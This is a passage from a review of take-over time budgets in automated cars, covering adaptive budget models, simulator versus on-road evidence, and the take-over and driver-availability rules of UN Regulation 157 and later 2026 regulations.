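Most other proposals for adaptive budgets add a planned buffer to a prediction of when this driver will respond.

Li, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Drivers’ visual-distracted take-over performance model*, measured distraction as the percentage of time the driver's face pointed towards the distracting object. They fitted an equation linking this percentage to the budget and the take-over buffer. The equation explained about 75% of the variation. A car can solve it for the budget, given the driver's current distraction and the smallest acceptable buffer. Because the equation includes the budget, it can allow for drivers who respond later when they have more time.

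*An Adaptive Time Budget Adjustment Strategy Based on a Take-Over Performance Model* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022), by the same team, studied drivers fatigued by monotony. According to the review by Liang and colleagues, the study compared buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 s, and 4 s was the shortest that kept collisions below a preset limit. Liang's team describes the result differently in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, reporting that every take-over succeeded and that drivers preferred the 4 s buffer. The difference matters because the buffer drivers prefer is not necessarily the shortest safe one.

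In their own experiment, Liang's team tested 57 drivers in a fixed-base simulator at Delft. The car drove at 100 km/h on a two-lane motorway and signalled them to take over 7 s before it would have reached a crash in their lane. Each driver did this nine times, in traffic of 0, 10 or 20 vehicles per kilometre and with a memory task at one of three levels of difficulty. Afterwards they rated the take-over and said how many seconds more or less they would have liked.

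None of the drivers crashed. Denser traffic led to harder braking, sharper steering and a stronger feeling of risk, but harder memory tasks did not significantly change braking or steering. Drivers did best with buffers of 5 and 6 s, and about equally well with either.

This does not show that a car should plan for a buffer of 5 to 6 s. Everyone had the same budget of 7 s, so only drivers who responded within 1 to 2 s had 5 to 6 s left. Those drivers may have been better drivers or had an easier situation. The experiment also could not show whether a buffer of 8 s would be better still, because that is longer than the whole budget.

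The drivers' stated wishes are more directly useful. Most wanted more than 7 s, and those who responded later wanted more:

preferred budget = 0.86 × take-over time + 6.14

A driver who took 2 s would typically have liked 7.9 s, and one who took 4 s would have liked 9.6 s. The preferred buffer hardly varied within two groups. Its median was 6.35 s for drivers who responded within about 3 s, and 5.30 s for slower ones. Liang's team therefore propose a rule with a buffer that stops growing:

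- If the predicted take-over time is 3 s or less, budget = predicted time + 6.35 s.
- If it is more than 3 s, budget = predicted time + 5.30 s.

The rule has an awkward drop at a predicted take-over time of 3 s. A driver with a predicted time of 2.9 s gets a budget of 9.25 s, but a slower driver with a predicted time of 3.1 s gets only 8.40 s. A single linear equation, like the one for preferred budgets, would avoid this.

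The rule's budgets differed from what drivers wanted by 13% less on average than a fixed 7 s did. But most drivers wanted more than 7 s, so a fixed 8.5 or 9 s might have done as well as the rule. The researchers also tested the rule on the same drivers whose answers they had used to create it, and nobody has yet driven with the budgets it sets.

A longer budget would also delay the driver's response. Suppose a driver responds after 2.5 s with a 7 s budget. The rule gives this driver 8.85 s, and by Gold's estimate the extra 1.85 s would delay the response by 0.7 s. The buffer would then be about 5.65 s instead of the planned 6.35 s. This error is small, but it always makes the buffer shorter than planned.

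### From the driver camera to the request

A car using this method would go through the following steps:

1. A camera in the cabin follows the driver's face and eyes, while sensors in the wheel and seat detect where the hands and body are.
2. The car's map and outside sensors give its speed, the traffic around it and the distance to the place where the automation will stop working.
3. A model combines this information into a predicted take-over time.
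4. The car adds the planned buffer to get the budget.
5. It multiplies the budget by its speed to get a distance, and sends the request when it is that far from the limit.

Suppose a car is travelling at 120 km/h and its map shows roadworks 2 km ahead. The driver is reading on a mounted tablet, and the model predicts 3.5 s. Adding 5.30 s gives a budget of 8.8 s, so the car should send the request 293 m before the roadworks. If the driver then picks up a phone and the prediction rises to 4.5 s, the car has to send the request 327 m before them. The car therefore has to repeat the calculation until it sends the request.

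Step 3 is the hardest. Liang and colleagues consider information about traffic and the driver's hands and posture well proven for predicting take-over time. They describe eye and face tracking as ready for use in one passage but still emerging in another. Poor light or an object in front of the face can make the tracking fail. Heart-rate sensors might reveal mental load, but drivers would have to wear them, and movement disturbs their readings.

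Some causes of a slow response are not visible from outside. Liang, Calvert and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the Role of Driver Perception in Takeover Time*, analysed 497 take-overs from the Delft experiment. Drivers generally took longer when they found the take-over demanding or doubted their own ability. But drivers who found it easy and felt very capable also took much longer, perhaps because they saw no need to hurry. The researchers measured these perceptions with questionnaires after each take-over, but a car would have to guess them beforehand.

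### What a wrong prediction does

The buffer has to absorb any error in the prediction. The table applies the rule from Delft to a driver who responds earlier or later than the car expected:

| Predicted take-over time | Actual take-over time | Budget | Buffer left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 s | 2.5 s | 8.85 s | 6.35 s |
| 2.5 s | 6.0 s | 8.85 s | 2.85 s |
| 2.5 s | 9.0 s | 8.85 s | None |
| 6.0 s | 2.5 s | 11.30 s | 8.80 s |

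A typical error of about 0.9 s, as in Gold's equation, would barely matter with a buffer of this size. The danger is a half-asleep driver whom the camera classifies as alert. Overestimating the take-over time is much less serious. In the last row, the request comes 2.45 s earlier than necessary.

A car should therefore base the time budget on the slow end of its prediction rather than on the most likely take-over time. It could use the time within which it predicts this driver will take over in 95 cases out of 100. If the prediction is less certain, for instance because sunglasses hide the driver's eyes, the car would then send the request earlier. Such an adaptive budget also protects slow drivers without giving everyone the long lead that only a few need.

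Setting the budget too short or too long also raises legal questions. Liang and colleagues point out that a crash after too short a budget may be the fault of the car's design, even if the driver was at the wheel. If a crash follows a long budget, the manufacturer could blame the driver for ignoring the request, and the driver could reply that months of generous warnings had encouraged carelessness. Courts would need a record of what the car predicted and when it sent the request.

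### The limit set by the sensors

For an unexpected obstacle, the range of the car's sensors limits the time budget, however it is calculated. With a range of 200 m, a car can give the driver the 8.85 s from the table above only at speeds up to about 81 km/h. At 120 km/h, it can give only 6 s. Liang's team accept this limit and intend their rule mainly for situations that are not urgent. When something appears suddenly, they expect the car to send the take-over request or take evasive action at once.

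The car can give the driver more time by braking. At a constant 120 km/h it covers 200 m in 6 s, but if it slows at a gentle 2 m/s² from the moment of the request, it takes 7.8 s. By then it has slowed to 64 km/h, which may surprise drivers behind. Tanshi and Söffker suggest automatic emergency braking for cases where the car calculates that the driver will not have enough time.

The car can also act before anything goes wrong. In 2017, Marberger and colleagues proposed measuring a driver's availability as the time budget minus the time the driver needs for a safe take-over. If the budget is 6 s, a driver who needs 4 s to respond and 3 s for the manoeuvre is 1 s short. The car could slow to 90 km/h, which raises the budget to 8 s, or prompt the driver to put the phone away while the road is still clear.

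## From simulators to real roads and the ten-second rule

Nearly all the evidence on time budgets comes from simulators. Of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled, 124 used a simulator, three took place on roads and two on test tracks, according to Martens and Zhang (2020) in *Transition from automated to manual driving*. Only 40 of the simulators were high-end.

Simulators can still be useful if they get the comparisons right. An experiment has relative validity if it correctly shows in which condition drivers respond more slowly, and absolute validity if its response times match those on the road. Martens and Zhang ask whether simulators offer only relative validity. If so, the finding that drivers respond later when they have more time would apply to real cars, but engineers could not rely on an average such as 2.72 s.

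### Objections to the take-over experiment

de Winter and colleagues object to more than the usual budgets of 5 to 7 s. They doubt that the standard experiment resembles automated driving at all, partly because it is so short. Among the pooled studies that reported a driving time, the average was 51 minutes including practice, and the median was 36 minutes. Drivers often took over several times in that period. The owner of a Level 3 car might ride for two quiet hours before the first request, so average take-over times of 1 to 4 s may be too optimistic.

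Several teams kept drivers in a simulator for 1.5 to 3 hours and found that they grew tired but could still take over quickly. De Winter and colleagues reply that drivers also learn from each request and respond faster, which can hide the effect of fatigue. They suggest observing people in everyday driving instead.

Drivers in a simulator also have less reason to hurry, because a crash hurts nobody. But they know that they are in an experiment and expect something to happen, which keeps them alert. The first effect lengthens take-over times and the second shortens them, and only a comparison with real roads can show which is stronger.

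Averages also leave out drivers who never respond. If 19 of 20 drivers take over after 2.7 s on average and the last one sleeps through the request, the published mean is still 2.7 s. Martens and Zhang describe collisions as outliers in the distribution of take-over times. De Winter and colleagues consider 5 or 7 s insufficient because of slow drivers, even though 7 s would prevent most crashes.

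Real cars do not always issue a take-over request, either. In the pooled studies, 93% of take-over times followed a request. De Winter and colleagues contrast this with Boggs and colleagues' analysis of 159,840 occasions when a test car's automation was switched off, about three quarters of them by the human driver. In crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, the system failed to detect the hazard and gave no warning.

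These figures show that a time budget protects nobody when the car fails to detect that it has reached its limits, a case that few experiments cover. They do not measure how often a Level 3 customer would get no request. Companies employ safety drivers to step in early, often before the car could detect the problem, and Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so its driver should have been watching the road.

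De Winter and colleagues also argue that a car able to issue take-over requests without fail could just as well drive itself. This goes too far, because recognising a limit is easier than overcoming it. A car can detect that fog has blocked its camera's view without being able to see through it.

Their claim that older braking research had already answered many of the questions is stronger. Reviews from the 1930s onwards showed that drivers react more slowly when the situation is more complex, with average times ranging from 0.25 s for releasing the accelerator in a stationary car to 1.65 s in demanding conditions. Yet only 5 of the 119 publications in the pooled set cite Green's well-known review of braking times. But braking research cannot show how long drivers take to put down a tablet and regain an overview of the traffic, because manual drivers rarely have to do either.

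### Take-over times on real roads

The fastest take-over times come from companies' reports on their own test drives. Liang and colleagues cite Favarò and colleagues (2019), who collected data on 1,143 take-overs from four manufacturers. Company averages ranged from 0.83 s to 3.10 s. Liang and colleagues calculate an overall average of 1.14 s, less than half the 2.72 s from the pooled studies. They conclude that real cars and simulators can give substantially different results.

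The overall average of 1.14 s mostly reflects the companies with fast drivers. The four company averages range from 0.83 s to 3.10 s, so their simple mean must be at least about 1.40 s. The overall average must therefore be weighted toward companies that reported more take-overs. The slowest company can have contributed at most about 14% of the cases.

The type of driver probably explains much of the difference from the simulator results. Safety drivers have training, their job is to watch the road, and they expect the automation to fail. A customer may be reading a magazine and may never have had an urgent take-over request. The model by Zhang and colleagues predicts 1.95 s for an alert simulator driver without a visual task in an urgent situation, which is much closer to 1.14 s. The company figures therefore apply better to a Level 2 car or a test programme than to a Level 3 car on sale,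 and they do not show that customers need less time.

Ordinary drivers also tend to respond faster in studies on real roads than in simulators. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, in *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, summarise several studies in which a hidden person drives a car that seems to drive itself. In one, people responded faster than in a simulator. In two others, responses became faster over successive rides, so the practice effect also occurs on the road.

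One on-road study that Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite found that drivers needed at least 15 s before they watched the road ahead as much as in normal manual driving. This fits the simulator evidence that drivers respond within seconds but take much longer to regain an overview.

In the researchers' own experiment, eight Dutch driving assessors, who train driving examiners, rode through real traffic jams in a converted Renault Espace. They sat in the back, behind a dummy steering wheel and a live view of the road, while a professional drove from the front. The experimenters issued 54 non-urgent and 34 urgent requests, and the assessors also took over 43 times without a request.

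Although the assessors were allowed to look away, nearly all of them kept watching the traffic. One said that "hands-off, brain-off" did not work for him. They also wanted to know why the car was asking them to take over, and looked for a cause when none was visible. The study did not report take-over times, and the assessors were experts thinking aloud, so it is weak evidence of how ordinary owners would behave. But it shows why short road tests can make people look better prepared than they would be after months of use.

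On a test track, researchers can use a real obstacle, as Pipkorn and colleagues did with a balloon car. De Winter and colleagues doubt that an ethics board would approve an experiment like *Take over!* in a real car without such precautions. They ask why, in that case, anyone should be allowed to sell a car that puts its owner in the same situation. Current regulations largely avoid this problem by requiring the car to deal with the obstacle.

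### What UN Regulation 157 requires

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the rules for automated lane keeping systems, the first widely regulated kind of Level 3 system. These systems steer, brake and accelerate on roads that have no pedestrians or cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. Its term for the take-over request is "transition demand".

When the car must issue the request depends on the cause:

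- For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver does nothing.
- For an unplanned event, such as bad weather or missing lane markings, it must come as soon as the car detects the event.
- For a failure that prevents the system from meeting the regulation, it must come immediately.

The car has to keep driving after a take-over request. It may slow down but must not stop unless the situation requires it, for example because something blocks the lane. The request starts with a visual signal and a sound or vibration. Within 4 s it has to become more insistent and include vibration, unless the car is standing still.

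If the driver still has not taken over, the car starts a minimum risk manoeuvre to bring itself to a stop. It may start the manoeuvre no earlier than 10 s after the request began, unless the car or the system has a severe failure, in which case it may start at once.

The ten seconds are therefore the minimum time the car must wait for the driver, not the time until a hazard. For a planned event, the car also needs room to brake. The regulation sets a target of no more than 4 m/s² for this stop, so a car that holds its speed *v* for the full ten seconds needs at least:

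distance = 10 × v + v² / (2 × 4)

Dividing this distance by the speed gives the time budget:

| Speed | Distance needed | Time budget | Time until the car has stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 201 m | 12.1 s | 14.2 s |
| 100 km/h | 374 m | 13.5 s | 16.9 s |
| 130 km/h | 524 m | 14.5 s | 19.0 s |

The driver can still take over while the car is braking, so at 130 km/h they have up to 19 s after the request to respond before the car stops. Braking more gently would require an earlier request, and slowing down during the ten seconds would shorten the distance travelled.

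Under the regulation, if a driver responds by taking hold of the wheel, the car may switch the automation off only if it confirms that the driver is attentive. Looking mainly at the road ahead is enough, as is looking at the mirrors. This prevents a driver from taking over while still staring at a phone, but it does not require drivers to check their mirrors, which many in the British study for the Department for Transport barely did.

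### When a hazard is too close for ten seconds

Some hazards, such as a load falling from a lorry, leave less than ten seconds to react. The car still has to issue a take-over request if it cannot continue, but it must not rely on the driver to prevent the collision. The regulation requires it to be able to stop before a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane at any operating speed.

If braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot avoid a collision, the car must carry out an emergency manoeuvre. It can brake as hard as possible, and it may steer around the obstacle if that is at least as safe. For a stationary obstacle, the distance at which this applies is:

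emergency distance = v² / (2 × 5)

Regulation 157 treats a situation as an emergency only if avoiding a collision requires braking at 5 m/s² or more. A car braking at that rate from 120 km/h stops in 111 m, a distance it covers in 3.3 s at 120 km/h. The crash in *Take over!* was 5 or 7 s away, so a car that detected it immediately could have stopped with steady braking at 3.3 or 2.4 m/s². Neither situation would count as an emergency, and the car would have to manage both without the driver.

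This answers much of the ethical objection by de Winter and colleagues, but it also supports their criticism of the experiment, because a simulated car that leaves the driver to avoid a visible wreck does not behave like an approved one. The results are still relevant to severe system failures, when the car may be unable to stop as it should, and to drivers who take over in a hurry without needing to.

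The regulation lets the car delay switching off the automation during an emergency manoeuvre until the danger has passed. The car may also reduce or ignore the driver's input if it detects that the input would cause an imminent collision. In principle, this protects a hurried driver who swerves into the next lane without looking, as long as the car's sensors have detected a vehicle there. The automation keeps running after the manoeuvre, so the driver may not have to take over at all.

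### Ten seconds compared with the experiments

Ten seconds is longer than the budgets in most take-over experiments, and most drivers can respond in that time. In the Braunschweig simulator, for example, nine in ten Tetris players would have switched off the automation in time.

But some drivers will need longer, as three did on the Volvo test track. Ten seconds also does not give most drivers a full picture of the traffic, since awareness kept improving with longer lead times in Tan and Zhang's experiment.

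Missing the deadline is also much less dangerous than in experiments where the budget ends in a collision. Under Regulation 157, the car switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, so a driver who responds after 12 s takes over a car that is already braking.

Some danger remains, however, because a car that stops in a motorway lane can surprise the traffic behind it. Any system approved for more than 60 km/h must therefore be able to change lanes during the stop, for instance to reach the hard shoulder, but it does so only if that reduces the risk. A system approved only for lower speeds may stop in its own lane, which is less of a problem in a traffic jam. An experiment that counts only collisions with an obstacle ahead would not measure this risk, and de Winter and colleagues recommend studying how take-overs affect the vehicles behind.

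Drivers who know that the car will stop by itself may also feel less need to hurry. If they respond according to how urgent a request seems, as Summala's work on braking suggests, take-over times measured in tests where a late response leads to a crash could underestimate how long drivers of these cars take. The regulation gives drivers some reason to respond, because after such a stop they cannot switch the automation on again until they restart the engine.

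### Keeping the driver available

A ten-second wait works only if the driver can respond. The car must request a take-over if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. It must also have detected at least two signs in the last 30 s that the driver is available, such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls.

If it has not, it warns the driver, and after 15 s at the latest it issues a take-over request. A system that uses all the time allowed could therefore wait 55 s after the driver's last sign of alertness before starting to stop:

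30 s without signs + 15 s of warning + 10 s after the request = 55 s

At 130 km/h, the car covers about 2 km in that time. This is acceptable while the automation works normally, but a driver who has just fallen asleep could be unable to help in a severe failure. The regulation does not explicitly ban sleep, but its checks should prevent a long sleep.

It also does not list the tasks a driver may do, and leaves rules on drivers' behaviour to individual countries. It does require the car's own displays to stop showing anything unrelated to driving as soon as a take-over request begins, but this does not cover a driver's own phone or a book. In the experiment by Wandtner, Schömig and Schmidt, drivers got their hands to the wheel sooner when their tablets were locked in a similar way.

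### Rules and cars in late 2026

Regulation 157 took effect in January 2021, initially for speeds of up to 60 km/h, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it. Amendments in force since January 2023 allow speeds of up to 130 km/h and automatic lane changes. Higher speeds make the take-over request more demanding for the sensors and map, because a planned stop needs more distance.

According to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), a UN forum in Geneva adopted broader rules on 24 June 2026, the first global regulations for fully autonomous vehicles, which are due to start in January 2027. One of them is a draft UN Regulation No. 185 on automated driving systems. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object. The regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them object.

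The new rules may not include a fixed ten-second lead time. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reports that the draft global technical regulation set no objective, quantitative performance requirements. If the same is true of Regulation No. 185, manufacturers would have to justify their own lead times. They could then adapt lead times to the driver, but these would be harder to compare between cars.

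Regulation 157 will remain relevant for systems approved under it. *UN R157* (2026), a page on the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, describes a proposed amendment that would exempt lane keeping systems from Regulation 157 if they are already approved under the new regulation. Manufacturers could then choose which of the two regulations to seek approval under.

Drafts for the new regulation are also more specific about where drivers look. The responsible working group has accepted a proposal, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, to divide the area relevant to driving into the three mirrors, the side windows, the windscreen and the instrument display. A driver might need to have looked at one or several of these zones, depending on the system and the situation. Requiring a mirror check before a lane change would address a weakness of Regulation 157, under which a look at the road ahead is enough.

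China is preparing its own mandatory standards. According to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026), they will add more detailed technical requirements for Level 3 and Level 4 and stronger requirements for training and informing users.

Few customers have much experience of Level 3. Bazilinskyy and colleagues list Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot and BMW Personal Pilot as commercially available systems. They also report that some manufacturers have recently paused their Level 3 offers, citing weak demand, expensive hardware and the narrow range of conditions in which the systems work. Rain, tunnels, roadworks and darkness can all trigger a take-over request, so drivers may get only short periods to do something else.

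Manufacturers of cars approved under Regulation 157 may give drivers more than ten seconds to take over. The tasks drivers are allowed to do while the system is driving depend on the system and national law.

Ashby (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US*, reports that the company's latest motorway system will let drivers in Germany take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h from the end of 2026, but they must always be ready to take over. Bierenkoven, in *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere*, classes the technology as Level 2, so drivers have to keep watching the road and cannot rely on ten seconds' notice to take over.
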